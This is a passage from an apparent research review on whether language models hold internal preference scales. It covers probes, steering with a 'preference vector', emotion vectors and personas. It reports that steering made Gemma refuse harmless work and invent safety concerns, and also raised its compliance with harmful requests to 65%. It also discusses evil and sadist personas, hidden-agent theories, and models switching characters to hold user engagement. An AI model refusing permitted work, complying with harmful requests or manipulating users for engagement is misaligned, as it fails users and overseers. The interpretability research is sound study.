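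Hyeon and colleagues tested many encodings in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves coloured cubes. The grid is small enough to calculate exactly how much information each encoding contains about actions and about value. Success depended much more on the information about actions. An encoding that kept only the directions to the goal did well, while one that kept only the value did badly.

The same problem appeared in simulated robots controlled by two policies, one that sets intermediate goals and one that carries them out. Designers often take the encoding of those goals from the value function. When Hyeon and colleagues instead trained the encoding together with the policy that carries out the goals, the success rate rose from 1% to 28% on a task with four cubes and from 5% to 53% on a task where the robot worked from images. In the cube tasks they checked, the value estimates rose reliably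 as the robot approached its goal, so poor estimates did not cause the problem.

This limitation applies to estimates of how good a situation is. A Q-learner estimates each action's value separately, so it can choose by comparing the estimates. The Crafter critic gives a single number for the whole situation, and two situations with the same number can require opposite moves.

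## Whether language models contain a valuation or only a description of the options

Unlike many reinforcement-learning agents, the language models that people talk to have no built-in value estimate, so researchers have to look for one in the activations, usually with a probe. But a probe can do well even if it detects only what the options are like, not how much the model values them.

Suppose half of a set of tasks are maths problems with an average utility of 1, and half are poems with an average utility of −1. Within each half, utilities have a standard deviation of 1. A probe that detects only whether a task is a maths problem accounts for half of the variance in utility, so its output correlates at 0.71 with the model's preferences, even though the probe has found only a description of the task. As *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, critics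 of probing have long warned that high accuracy may come from surface features of the text or from memorisation.

### Early probes

*Representation Engineering* (2023) tested whether models understand which of two situations would be preferred. It examined their activations for scenarios of high and low utility, without labelling which were which. The activations varied far more along one direction than along any other, and this direction separated the good scenarios from the bad ones. But a model could learn from human writing that a holiday is better than a broken leg, and represent this as a fact about people rather than as a preference of its own.

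Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' own choices, then trained probes to predict each outcome's average utility and its noise from a model's activations for that outcome alone. In small models, these predictions accounted for choices between pairs of outcomes little better than chance. In larger models, they did almost as well as the fitted utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such models contain representations of utility. However, larger models also describe outcomes in more detail and choose more consistently, which gives a probe more information to use and a less noisy target to predict. Accuracy would probably rise with model size even if the probes found only descriptions.

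### Predicting choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues tried harder to separate a valuation from a description of the options. They drew their 6,000 tasks from five collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust its settings and tested it on the other 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. They call the probe's list of weights the preference vector.

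They also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and predicted the utilities of the tasks in each topic with a probe trained on the other 13 topics. The table shows the correlations between predicted and fitted utilities.

| Model | New tasks | Topics left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe that only detected maths would fail to predict preferences among poems or coding tasks, so the small drop in the last column is good evidence that the probe is not a simple topic detector. But it could still predict utilities in a topic it wasn't trained on by using descriptive features that apply to almost any subject, such as whether a task is harmful or has a definite answer.

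To estimate how well a description of the options alone can predict utilities, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder doesn't carry out tasks or choose between them. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted utilities better than the encoder's probe did, and the gap grew when a topic was left out.

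This comparison is useful but not decisive, because the encoder has only 8 billion parameters, and a larger network might describe tasks better without valuing them. The baseline may also be partly evaluative, because Gilg and colleagues trained it to predict the same utilities, and they point out that information about what is good or bad may help any network that models language. The encoder's probe separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did at one of the positions they tested.

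### Changing what the model favours

Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. They then measured how much each instruction changed the model's choices and the probe's scores. For tasks on the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

They also set preferences against each other. One prompt told the model that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, and one of the tasks was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority, but across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's scores still correlated at 0.88 with changes in choice. In another experiment, the model read a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied, for example between loving and hating talks on AI. Of 50 tasks, the one that matched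 the sentence had the largest rise in score between the two versions in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The preference vector also partly carries over to other characters that Gemma plays, including an evil one that favours harmful tasks.

These results rule out a fixed description of the task, but a description of how well the task suits someone could change in the same way. A person who reads that Anna adores cheese can tell that she would enjoy a cheese tasting without wanting to go to one themselves. A network trained to predict what people write and do probably needs to represent facts like this.

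The text encoder's probe normally scored true statements above false ones, but an instruction to lie reversed the order. So a score can change with context even in a network that never chooses anything, which is another reason for caution. A realist would count a representation of what suits a character as a valuation only if the model acted on it.

### Shifting the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma with the preference vector on 150 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders. When they boosted one task and lowered the other by 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They settled on 6% after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but the effect is far too large to be explained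 by that choice.

Steering only one of the two tasks had a weaker effect than steering both. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's activations was enough to make Gemma avoid it, but raising them made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, so steering can't raise their value much further.

The vector might instead make a task more prominent, so that the model is more likely to write about it. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation of this kind. But steering also changed Gemma's behaviour when it was given only one request. It refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns when they subtracted the vector. Its rating of its willingness on a scale from 1 to 10 went from 0 when they subtracted the vector to 12 when they added it. Prominence alone doesn't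 explain these changes well.

The other end of the range is harder to interpret. Adding the vector raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, which would make sense if every task had become more attractive. But Gemma also refused some harmless work as beneath it. If the vector measured only how much the model favours its current task, adding more of it should not cause a refusal. Gilg and colleagues describe the vector's effect on open-ended prompts as a positive or negative stance, which is broader than a preference for one task over another.

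Steering did not work on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Adding the vector rather than subtracting it changed Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Making the vector up to forty times as large did not reliably increase this effect. This was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen's design may also be partly responsible, because it processes each word with only some of its components, and other researchers have found such models harder to steer. Even so, the probe's accuracy did not show whether its direction could control choice.

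Steering would be better evidence about preference strength if researchers predicted the size of its effect in advance, as in the monkey experiments. Suppose a probe assigns one task a utility of 1.5 and another 0.5. Steering the first down by 0.5 and the second up by 0.5 should then leave the model indifferent, and a pair with a gap of 3 should require a push three times as large. If the push required grew in proportion to the gap, the encoded gaps would correspond to strengths of preference. A swing from 1% to 99% shows only that a large enough push can reverse the choice.

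### Emotion concepts and preference

A probe trained on choices may pick up anything that is correlated with them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, reduced this risk by finding emotion vectors without using choices. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character felt that emotion. To get the vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

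They then paired 64 activities in every possible combination and asked Claude which of the two it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They summarised the answers as Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Separately, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured each emotion vector's activation over the words describing the activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

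For the steering test, the researchers added an emotion vector over the descriptions of half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If Claude had been indifferent between a steered activity and an unsteered one, it would now choose the steered one 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Both shifts are much smaller than the 1,882-point gap between the trusted task and the fraud. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well that vector had predicted the original scores.

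This pattern is impressive because the way the vectors were built didn't guarantee that they would predict Claude's preferences. It suggests that what Claude learned about characters' emotions also influences which activities it says it prefers. But the experiment recorded only a preference for A or B, and Claude didn't have to carry out the activity it picked.

The emotion vectors could also be descriptions. A network can represent an activity as something that makes people blissful, and adding the "blissful" vector to the activity's words may work much like rewording its description to sound more pleasant. The model would then choose differently because its representation of the option had become inaccurate, even though its values had not changed. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as concepts relevant to the current part of the text, and report that the vectors do not by themselves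 track the assistant's emotional state. The experiment therefore shows that these concepts affect choice, but not that they measure how Claude itself regards each activity.

### Liking something or agreeing with it

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, though Gilg and colleagues never trained it to do so. They asked each model to say 500 true and 500 false statements, using only statements that the models could judge correctly. The vector's scores were higher on average for the true statements, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true statement would outscore a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

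An honest assistant might prefer saying true things, in which case a measure of preference should separate true statements from false ones. But the vector may encode something more general, such as approval or agreement.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found such a general direction in another model, Qwen2.5-14B. They asked it to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and recorded its activations just before it answered. The direction along which these activations varied most had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's stance. Steering the model along this direction changed whether it judged news headlines positive or negative. It also shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

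Lu and colleagues then compared this direction with two others, one from the model's judgments of whether words were positive or negative, and one from its judgments of simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b". They scored the same items along each pair of directions, and the scores correlated at 0.964 for the word direction and 0.995 for the fact direction. They call the original direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to encode both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

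The two correlations may overstate how similar the directions are. If true statements form one tight group of activations and false statements another, any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will give almost perfectly correlated scores, even if the directions differ in other ways. The steering results are better evidence of a shared mechanism, and Lu and colleagues repeated the main ones in eight models. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, so it seems to track agreement rather than truth.

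Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model supported this answer with the false claim that "i" comes before "h".

Nobody has shown that the Valence-Assent Axis and Gilg and colleagues' preference vector are the same direction, and the two studies used different models. If the preference vector measures general approval, it is a poor measure of preference strength, because a high score could mean either that a model strongly favours an option or that it is very sure a statement is true. Researchers could distinguish between these by testing the vector on true statements about bad events and false statements about good ones, such as an accurate report of a disaster and an invented report of a rescue.

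### Expecting to succeed

A model may also represent how likely it is to do a task well. To find neurons that track this, Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model would reach a correct answer, then removed the inputs the small network relied on least. It predicted about as well with less than 1% of the activations in a layer. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons", after the neurons that encode value in animals.

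In one model, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. The damage seemed specific to reasoning. In one layer, removing value neurons lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because their method may have picked out unusually large activations. Setting those to zero could disrupt a network regardless of what they encode.

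Even if value neurons encode the probability of a correct answer, that probability is not a preference. A model can be almost certain to get a sum right and still choose to write a poem instead. It could expect that it would succeed at writing a convincing fraudulent email, yet strongly prefer not to write one. The value neurons are more like the Go program's estimate of its chance of winning.

A preference probe could still be measuring expected success instead of preference. If a model tends to choose tasks it does well, a probe could predict many of those choices from the model's confidence. Asking the model for deliberately wrong answers might separate confidence from preference, just as telling the Go program to lose would.

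### A ranking that predates the assistant

Companies make assistants from base models, which have learned only to predict text, by training them further to follow requests. This step is called instruction tuning. If a base model already ranks options much as the assistant does, the ranking may have begun as a pattern in human writing.

In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026), three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had to choose which of two groups of people should receive the same benefit, such as an improvement in healthcare. There were 15 options, defined by race, gender or both, plus "people in general". All three models put White men last and Black women at or near the top. The base versions ranked the groups in almost the same order as the instruction-tuned versions, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

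Instruction tuning mainly widened the gaps between groups. The distance between the highest and lowest groups grew by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3, depending on the model. On the fitted scale, the base version of Qwen would choose its top group over its bottom group 79% of the time, and the tuned version 99.8%. For Mistral, the figures are 58% and 94%. The fitting method assumes a fixed amount of noise, so the larger gaps could also mean that tuning made the models' answers less random.

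Sainath also looked for the ranking inside the tuned models by giving them 25 neutral sentences about each group, such as one about a Black woman walking to the grocery store. A probe trained on the average activations for 14 groups predicted the utility of the remaining group. The predictions explained 62% to 89% of the variance in utility, depending on the model.

This is a clear case in which a probe could predict utility from description alone. The utilities follow a fairly regular pattern by race and gender, so a probe trained on activations for Black men and White women could predict the utility for Black women well. The probe's direction overlapped considerably with the direction that separates women from men in the activations. The sentences also didn't give the models a choice to make, and there were only 15 averages to fit.

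The base models' ranking suggests where the pattern came from, but doesn't settle whether it is a valuation. Sainath proposes that internet writing contains more advocacy for disadvantaged groups, though the study did not examine the training text. A base model could represent which groups writers tend to support, and instruction tuning could then make this description influence the assistant's answers more. The assistant's behaviour would show stronger preferences without any new representation of value. A realist might call the old representation a valuation once it had this role, but a probe on neutral sentences can't show whether or when that happened.

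### Separate valuations or a comparison

A linear probe trained on pairs of options can't show whether a model values each option separately or only compares them. Let **a** and **b** be the activations for two options and **w** the probe's weights. A probe that reads the difference between the options computes

**w** · (**a** − **b**) = **w** · **a** − **w** · **b**

The right-hand side gives each option a separate score and subtracts one from the other. So a probe trained on comparisons always ranks options as if each had its own value, whether or not the network represents them that way.

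*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) addresses this problem and corrects an earlier claim. The study used Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model read pairs of replies from a dataset in which a person had marked the better one, and probes of its internal states predicted which reply the person preferred. The results therefore concern how well a network represents people's preferences, but the same problem applies to probes of a model's own preferences.

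In the first version of the paper, a small evaluator network picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time and a linear probe on pairs did so 84.5% of the time. A probe that judged each reply separately was right only 21.75% of the time, well below chance. Kirin concluded that the model encoded preference as a comparison. The corrected version withdraws that evidence, for two main reasons:

- The test always showed the evaluator the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whatever came first. With the order reversed, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%.
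- Material from the same pair appeared in both the training and test data. One probe had in effect seen the answers, while the other tended to give a reply the label of its partner, which was always the opposite.

A second version of the paper fixed these problems for the probes but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ, so about 8% of the test pairs became identical. With everything corrected, the linear probe on pairs picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time. The probe that scored replies separately reached 60.8% when Kirin used its scores to rank the same pairs, so the apparent evidence for a comparison disappeared. Both probes did better than picking the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time.

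More flexible probes can distinguish the two possibilities in principle. Separate scores for each option can't reproduce circular preferences, like those of the tenant choosing among three apartments, but a nonlinear network that takes both options as input could. Kirin trained one such network, and another that scored each reply separately before subtracting. The first reached 65.6% and the second 64.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, which Kirin calls unresolved under a rule set before the test. If the model does encode a comparison that separate scores would miss, these results show little sign of it.

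Gilg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by probing activations from prompts that each contained only one task. Whatever the probe detected must therefore be available before any comparison. But this doesn't show that the model compares two such values when it chooses between tasks.

Another of their experiments tested what Gemma stores once it has read both tasks. They ran a prompt with the tasks in one order, then copied the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn into a run with the order reversed. In one set of 200 prompts, this reversed Gemma's choice about 84% of the time. When they kept the tasks but renamed their labels, it did so 75% of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activations still changed the choice about 31% of the time, apparently by indicating a position. By the end of the user's turn, Gemma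 seems to have stored which task it will choose and where that task is, but the experiment doesn't show whether two separate values produced the choice.

### One direction among several

Gilg and colleagues claim to have found a direction that predicts and controls preference, but not that it is the only one. To look for others, they removed the preference vector from Gemma's recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted preferences on the usual mix of tasks almost as well as the original, but did much worse on topics left out of training. Many directions therefore carry enough information to predict choices within familiar topics, but the signal that generalises to new topics is concentrated in the first.

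Removing the direction while Gemma was choosing left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best. If Gemma relied on the direction, many choices should have changed. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

The preference vector can control Gemma's choices, but Gemma can make nearly all the same choices without it. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the network spreads the computation over many directions, and a large push along one of them can override the rest. They add that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, although the effect of random directions makes this less convincing.

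The difference matters to a realist. If Gemma spreads one valuation over several directions, the preference vector partly measures something that causes its choices. If Gemma normally chooses on other grounds, an experimenter can use the vector to control its choices, but the vector is not why Gemma normally makes them. Removing a larger group of directions together could help distinguish these cases, provided Gemma could still understand the tasks. If it could describe two tasks accurately but no longer chose between them as before, that would be much better evidence that the removed directions had carried a valuation.

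## Whether a model has one scale or one for each persona

A language model can play characters that want opposite things. As a helpful assistant it favours writing a poem over writing a phishing email, but as a villain it may favour the email. A scale found inside the network could therefore belong to the character, with a separate scale for each persona, or to the model, with the same scale for every persona. It could also belong to neither, if the network only represents what would suit whichever character the text is about.

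Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why models play characters. A network that learns to predict human writing has to model the people in it, including what they want. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. On this account, we can ask what the Assistant prefers, much as we can ask what Hamlet wants, even if the network that produces its words wants nothing.

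### One direction for opposite preferences

Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference vector to Gemma's choices as the default assistant, then tested whether it also works for other characters. They wrote prompts for six: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character who enjoys cruelty, and Aura, who believes it has conscious experiences. They measured each character's utilities over the same 6,000 tasks. The correlation between the evil character's utilities and the assistant's was −0.15, so no single set of utilities could predict the choices of both well.

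If the probe picked up the assistant's preferences whatever character Gemma was playing, its scores should also have correlated with the evil character's utilities at about −0.15. They correlated at 0.24, which has the right sign but accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other characters. In all 42 pairings of a probe with a character it wasn't trained on, the probe predicted that character's utilities better than the training character's utilities did.

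A second experiment used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For each request, Gilg and colleagues inserted a reply that fulfilled it, as if Gemma had written it, and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply. On average, harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher with the evil prompt.

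A description of the conversation might be enough to produce this reversal, so they ran the same test with the text encoder, which never chooses between tasks. The evil prompt shrank the encoder's gap by about two thirds, from −3.23 to −1.01, but did not reverse it. This is reasonable evidence that Gemma's activations carry something beyond a description of the conversation. However, the reversal appeared clearly only on Gemma and only at the end of the reply. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's request on both models, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it.

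Steering gave the most consistent results. Gilg and colleagues boosted one task and lowered the other along the assistant's preference vector while Gemma played each of the six characters. On average, Gemma chose a given task about 5% of the time when they lowered it and 95% of the time when they boosted it.

These results suggest that the characters use the same machinery to value things but have different values. Suppose a phishing email scores −2 along the direction and a bedtime story scores 2 while Gemma plays the assistant, and the scores are 1 and −1 while it plays the villain. The direction means roughly "favoured by the current character" in both cases. Raising a task's score makes either character more likely to choose it.

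When Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector while the model answered open-ended questions, the villain became crueller. Its average evilness rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. If the vector encoded harmlessness, adding it should have made the villain kinder. Boosting one of two harmless tasks also affected the villain more than the assistant, presumably because the villain's scores for harmless tasks start lower and have more room to rise.

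Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote messages in which the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's response, such as a cheerful announcement of a reckless investment. The same emotion vectors were active at the end of the user's message and just before the assistant's reply, but their levels at those two points barely correlated (0.11). The model seems to use one set of vectors to represent both speakers' emotions.

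### How much the characters share

Characters share only part of the signal that a probe picks up. When a probe trained on one character scored tasks while Gemma played another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the character it was trained on, and at 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. Training a probe on four characters instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised its average correlation with a new character's utilities from 0.49 to 0.71. A probe trained only on the assistant therefore picks up both a signal common to the characters and features specific to the assistant.

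Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activations and found another direction that tracked the characters' utilities almost as well. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode even a trait such as assertiveness differently depending on which persona is active, and that probes may become less reliable outside the standard assistant persona. Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared" in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, but the current version of their paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the numbers better.

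Changing the network's weights instead of its prompt produced the clearest failure. After training on 1,485 examples meant to make it a sadist, Qwen chose the harmful task 78% of the time. Each probe predicted its own persona's utilities well, scoring 0.94 for the default assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But the assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the assistant's.

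A score near zero does not quite prove that nothing carried over. For the prompted characters, the test was whether a probe scored higher than the correlation between the character's utilities and the assistant's. The sadist ranked harmful requests among its favourite topics and mathematics last, roughly the reverse of the assistant's order. If its utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.4, for example, a probe that scored −0.10 would have passed the test but would still be useless for predicting what the sadist wants.

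Changing the weights does not always prevent transfer. Gilg and colleagues tested eleven versions of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have different characters, such as sarcastic, loving or secretly malicious. For all eleven, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted the character's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did, although using the best-performing layer for each character somewhat overstates the probe's performance. The malicious version's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.14 and with the probe's predictions at 0.25, almost the same as for the evil prompt on Gemma. The sadist may have differed because Qwen is larger and has more room for separate representations, or because its training changed the model more.

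Another possible explanation draws on *Where is the Mind?* by Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who also worked on the preference-vector study. The paper distinguishes shallow roles from deeper personas, which are stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to. An assistant that role-plays Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed deeply into the character does not. Gemma's villain may be closer to a role, since it sometimes broke character and said it was a harmless AI assistant. If one persona was playing all six prompted characters, that could explain why they shared a direction that a model retrained as a sadist did not share.

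### Preference or obedience

All of Gemma's personas came from prompts, so the preference vector might track how well a task fits the prompt instead of how strongly the model prefers it. When a prompt tells Gemma to love cruelty, a cruel task fits the prompt best, so a measure of fit would reverse under the evil prompt just as the preference vector did.

The steering results count against the simplest version of this objection. If adding the vector made Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely, it should have pushed the villain towards the harmful task wherever the researchers added it. Instead, when they used it to boost the harmless task, the villain usually chose that task, against its prompt. The Llama experiment also had no persona prompt to follow, because the characters were in the model's weights. And the probe tracked the model's choices even when a prompt gave it a love of cheese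 and a conflicting dislike of maths without saying which should take priority.

These results don't exclude a subtler version, in which the vector encodes which option the situation calls for. Boosting a task would then mark it as the one Gemma is supposed to do. This would explain why the villain accepts a boosted harmless task, and it would also apply to characters in the weights. The results of open-ended steering fit this version less well, because nothing in the situation called for the steered assistant to refuse work as beneath it.

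A direct test would be to order a persona to choose against its preference, for example by telling the villain to choose whichever task it finds more boring. A measure of what the situation calls for should then score the dull task higher, while a measure of preference should still score the cruel one higher. For the default assistant, preference may be hard to separate from what the situation calls for, even in principle, because its training rewarded it for doing what was called for.

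### Characters that change during a conversation

A prompt fixes the character at the start, but conversations can also change it gradually. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using factual questions and mostly Gemma-3-27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether the answer was true. Some training examples came after a user had declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers. This kept the classifier from relying on which answer Gemma was about to give.

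They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The classifier still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the conversation, so false answers looked true. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

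In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. Gemma's representations of the relevant facts switched each time it changed sides. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed them much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing and do not reflect a lasting change in its beliefs.

They tested only a few conversations, and none of the tests measured preferences. But the same risk applies to a preference probe. If researchers fit it to a model's choices at the start of a conversation, its scores might mean something else twenty messages later. The direction could keep its meaning while the values change, as with the two judges, or it could stop encoding preference.

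Steering can help tell these apart. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering could push answers in opposite directions at different points in a conversation, so what their direction represents may have changed. Steering with the preference vector has had more consistent effects so far. When Gilg and colleagues moved the evil prompt to an earlier message, steering both tasks still changed the chance of choosing a given task from about 10% to 90%. But moving the prompt added only one short exchange, and nothing in that exchange changed the character.

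Beckmann and Butlin studied how a character persists from one message to the next. They used a conversation that gradually leads the model Qwen3-32B to talk like Aura. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then edited only the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them towards the ordinary assistant and leaving the text unchanged, and it called itself a language model every time. The character therefore depends partly on internal states that the model carries forward, not only on the words of the conversation. This small experiment did not test whether the model's preferences would change along with its description of itself.

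### Whose preferences they are

Suppose a persona called Aura emerges halfway through a conversation and prefers philosophy to the spreadsheets the assistant was happy to format. Either one agent's preferences have changed or a different agent has taken over. Beckmann and Butlin consider three things that could be the agent: the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which a given model plays it.

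Chalmers instead attributes quasi-desires to the thread of a conversation, which continues even if the company switches it to a different model. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model has to rebuild every internal state from the transcript using its own weights, and may end up with different plans. The objection is serious for a realist about preferences, because a value scale in Gemma's activations would not carry over to Qwen. A thread that included both models would therefore have no single inner scale.

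The table shows how many agents each account would count in three cases.

| The agent is | Aura replaces the assistant | Another model takes over | The same model plays the assistant in two conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation thread (Chalmers) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A model in one conversation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A persona in one conversation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A persona across conversations | 2 | 2 | 1 |
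| A hidden agent in the model | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two persona accounts are clearly better for measuring preference strength, because a persona's choices are more likely to fit one scale. An interpretationist has reason to adopt one of them, since they can predict far more by attributing preferences to the assistant and the villain separately than by attributing an average of the two to Gemma. These accounts have a drawback, which is that a persona can begin halfway through a conversation with access to another persona's plans and memories. A persona that exists across conversations also has no memories connecting its parts.

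The last row of the table is the idea that a single agent with its own goals is behind every character. AI researchers often picture this agent as a shoggoth, an alien monster wearing a mask. Gilg and colleagues looked for a version of this in which the assistant's preferences underlie every other character's. They trained probes on one character, applied them to another, and removed from the predictions whatever the two characters' utilities could explain. What remained was no closer to the assistant's preferences than to other characters', and it was slightly closer to the mathematician's.

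That is evidence against a hidden assistant, but only weak evidence against a hidden agent with unfamiliar goals. Such an agent's preferences might not resemble those of any character in the comparison. If it played its characters faithfully, their choices between everyday tasks would not reveal it.

Marks and colleagues describe a possibility between a hidden agent and a set of characters. A company might train a model to keep users engaged, and the model might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. The model would then behave as if it preferred engagement, even though none of its characters did. A probe trained on any one character's choices could miss this preference, because the preference would affect only which character appears.

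They also report an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences showed up outside the Assistant's replies. The model had to continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. The toss would decide the user's next request, with heads meaning a probability question about dice and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favoured the outcome that led to the more agreeable task across 50 variants, including ones with heads and tails swapped. The base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

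The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth picture would suggest. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Repeating the experiment after a conversation with a villain would help distinguish these explanations. If the coin then favoured the poisoning script, the preference would belong to whichever character was active. If it still favoured the dice, the preference would seem to persist when the character changes.

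## What an inner scale would and would not show about goals

Behaviour is goal-directed when an outcome the agent pursues explains it. Goals usually affect many kinds of behaviour. Someone who wants to save giant pandas might donate money or work late on a grant application, as well as answering "pandas" when a researcher asks whether she would rather save pandas or jellyfish. A language model could give that answer every time and do nothing else for pandas. So choices between pairs of options are not enough to show whether an agent has goals, however well they fit a scale.

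### Favoured outcomes as prizes

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they favour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or enacting different policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

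The models then did four kinds of writing: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, gives an example in which the model argues for replacing street parking with bike lanes, and a winning essay would save 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize.

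If the models wanted the outcomes they favoured, they should have written better to get them. But their writing was not reliably better for the favoured outcome in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Zhou and Ackerman used several other comparisons to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice.

| First version | Second version | How often the first won |
| --- | --- | --- |
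| Favoured outcome | Disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Favoured outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Plain request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons between favoured and disfavoured outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the 51.2% is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the prizes could have had a small effect, but one much smaller than the effect of asking for effort. Asking for effort made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, while a favoured outcome added about 2 words. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help, and larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality.

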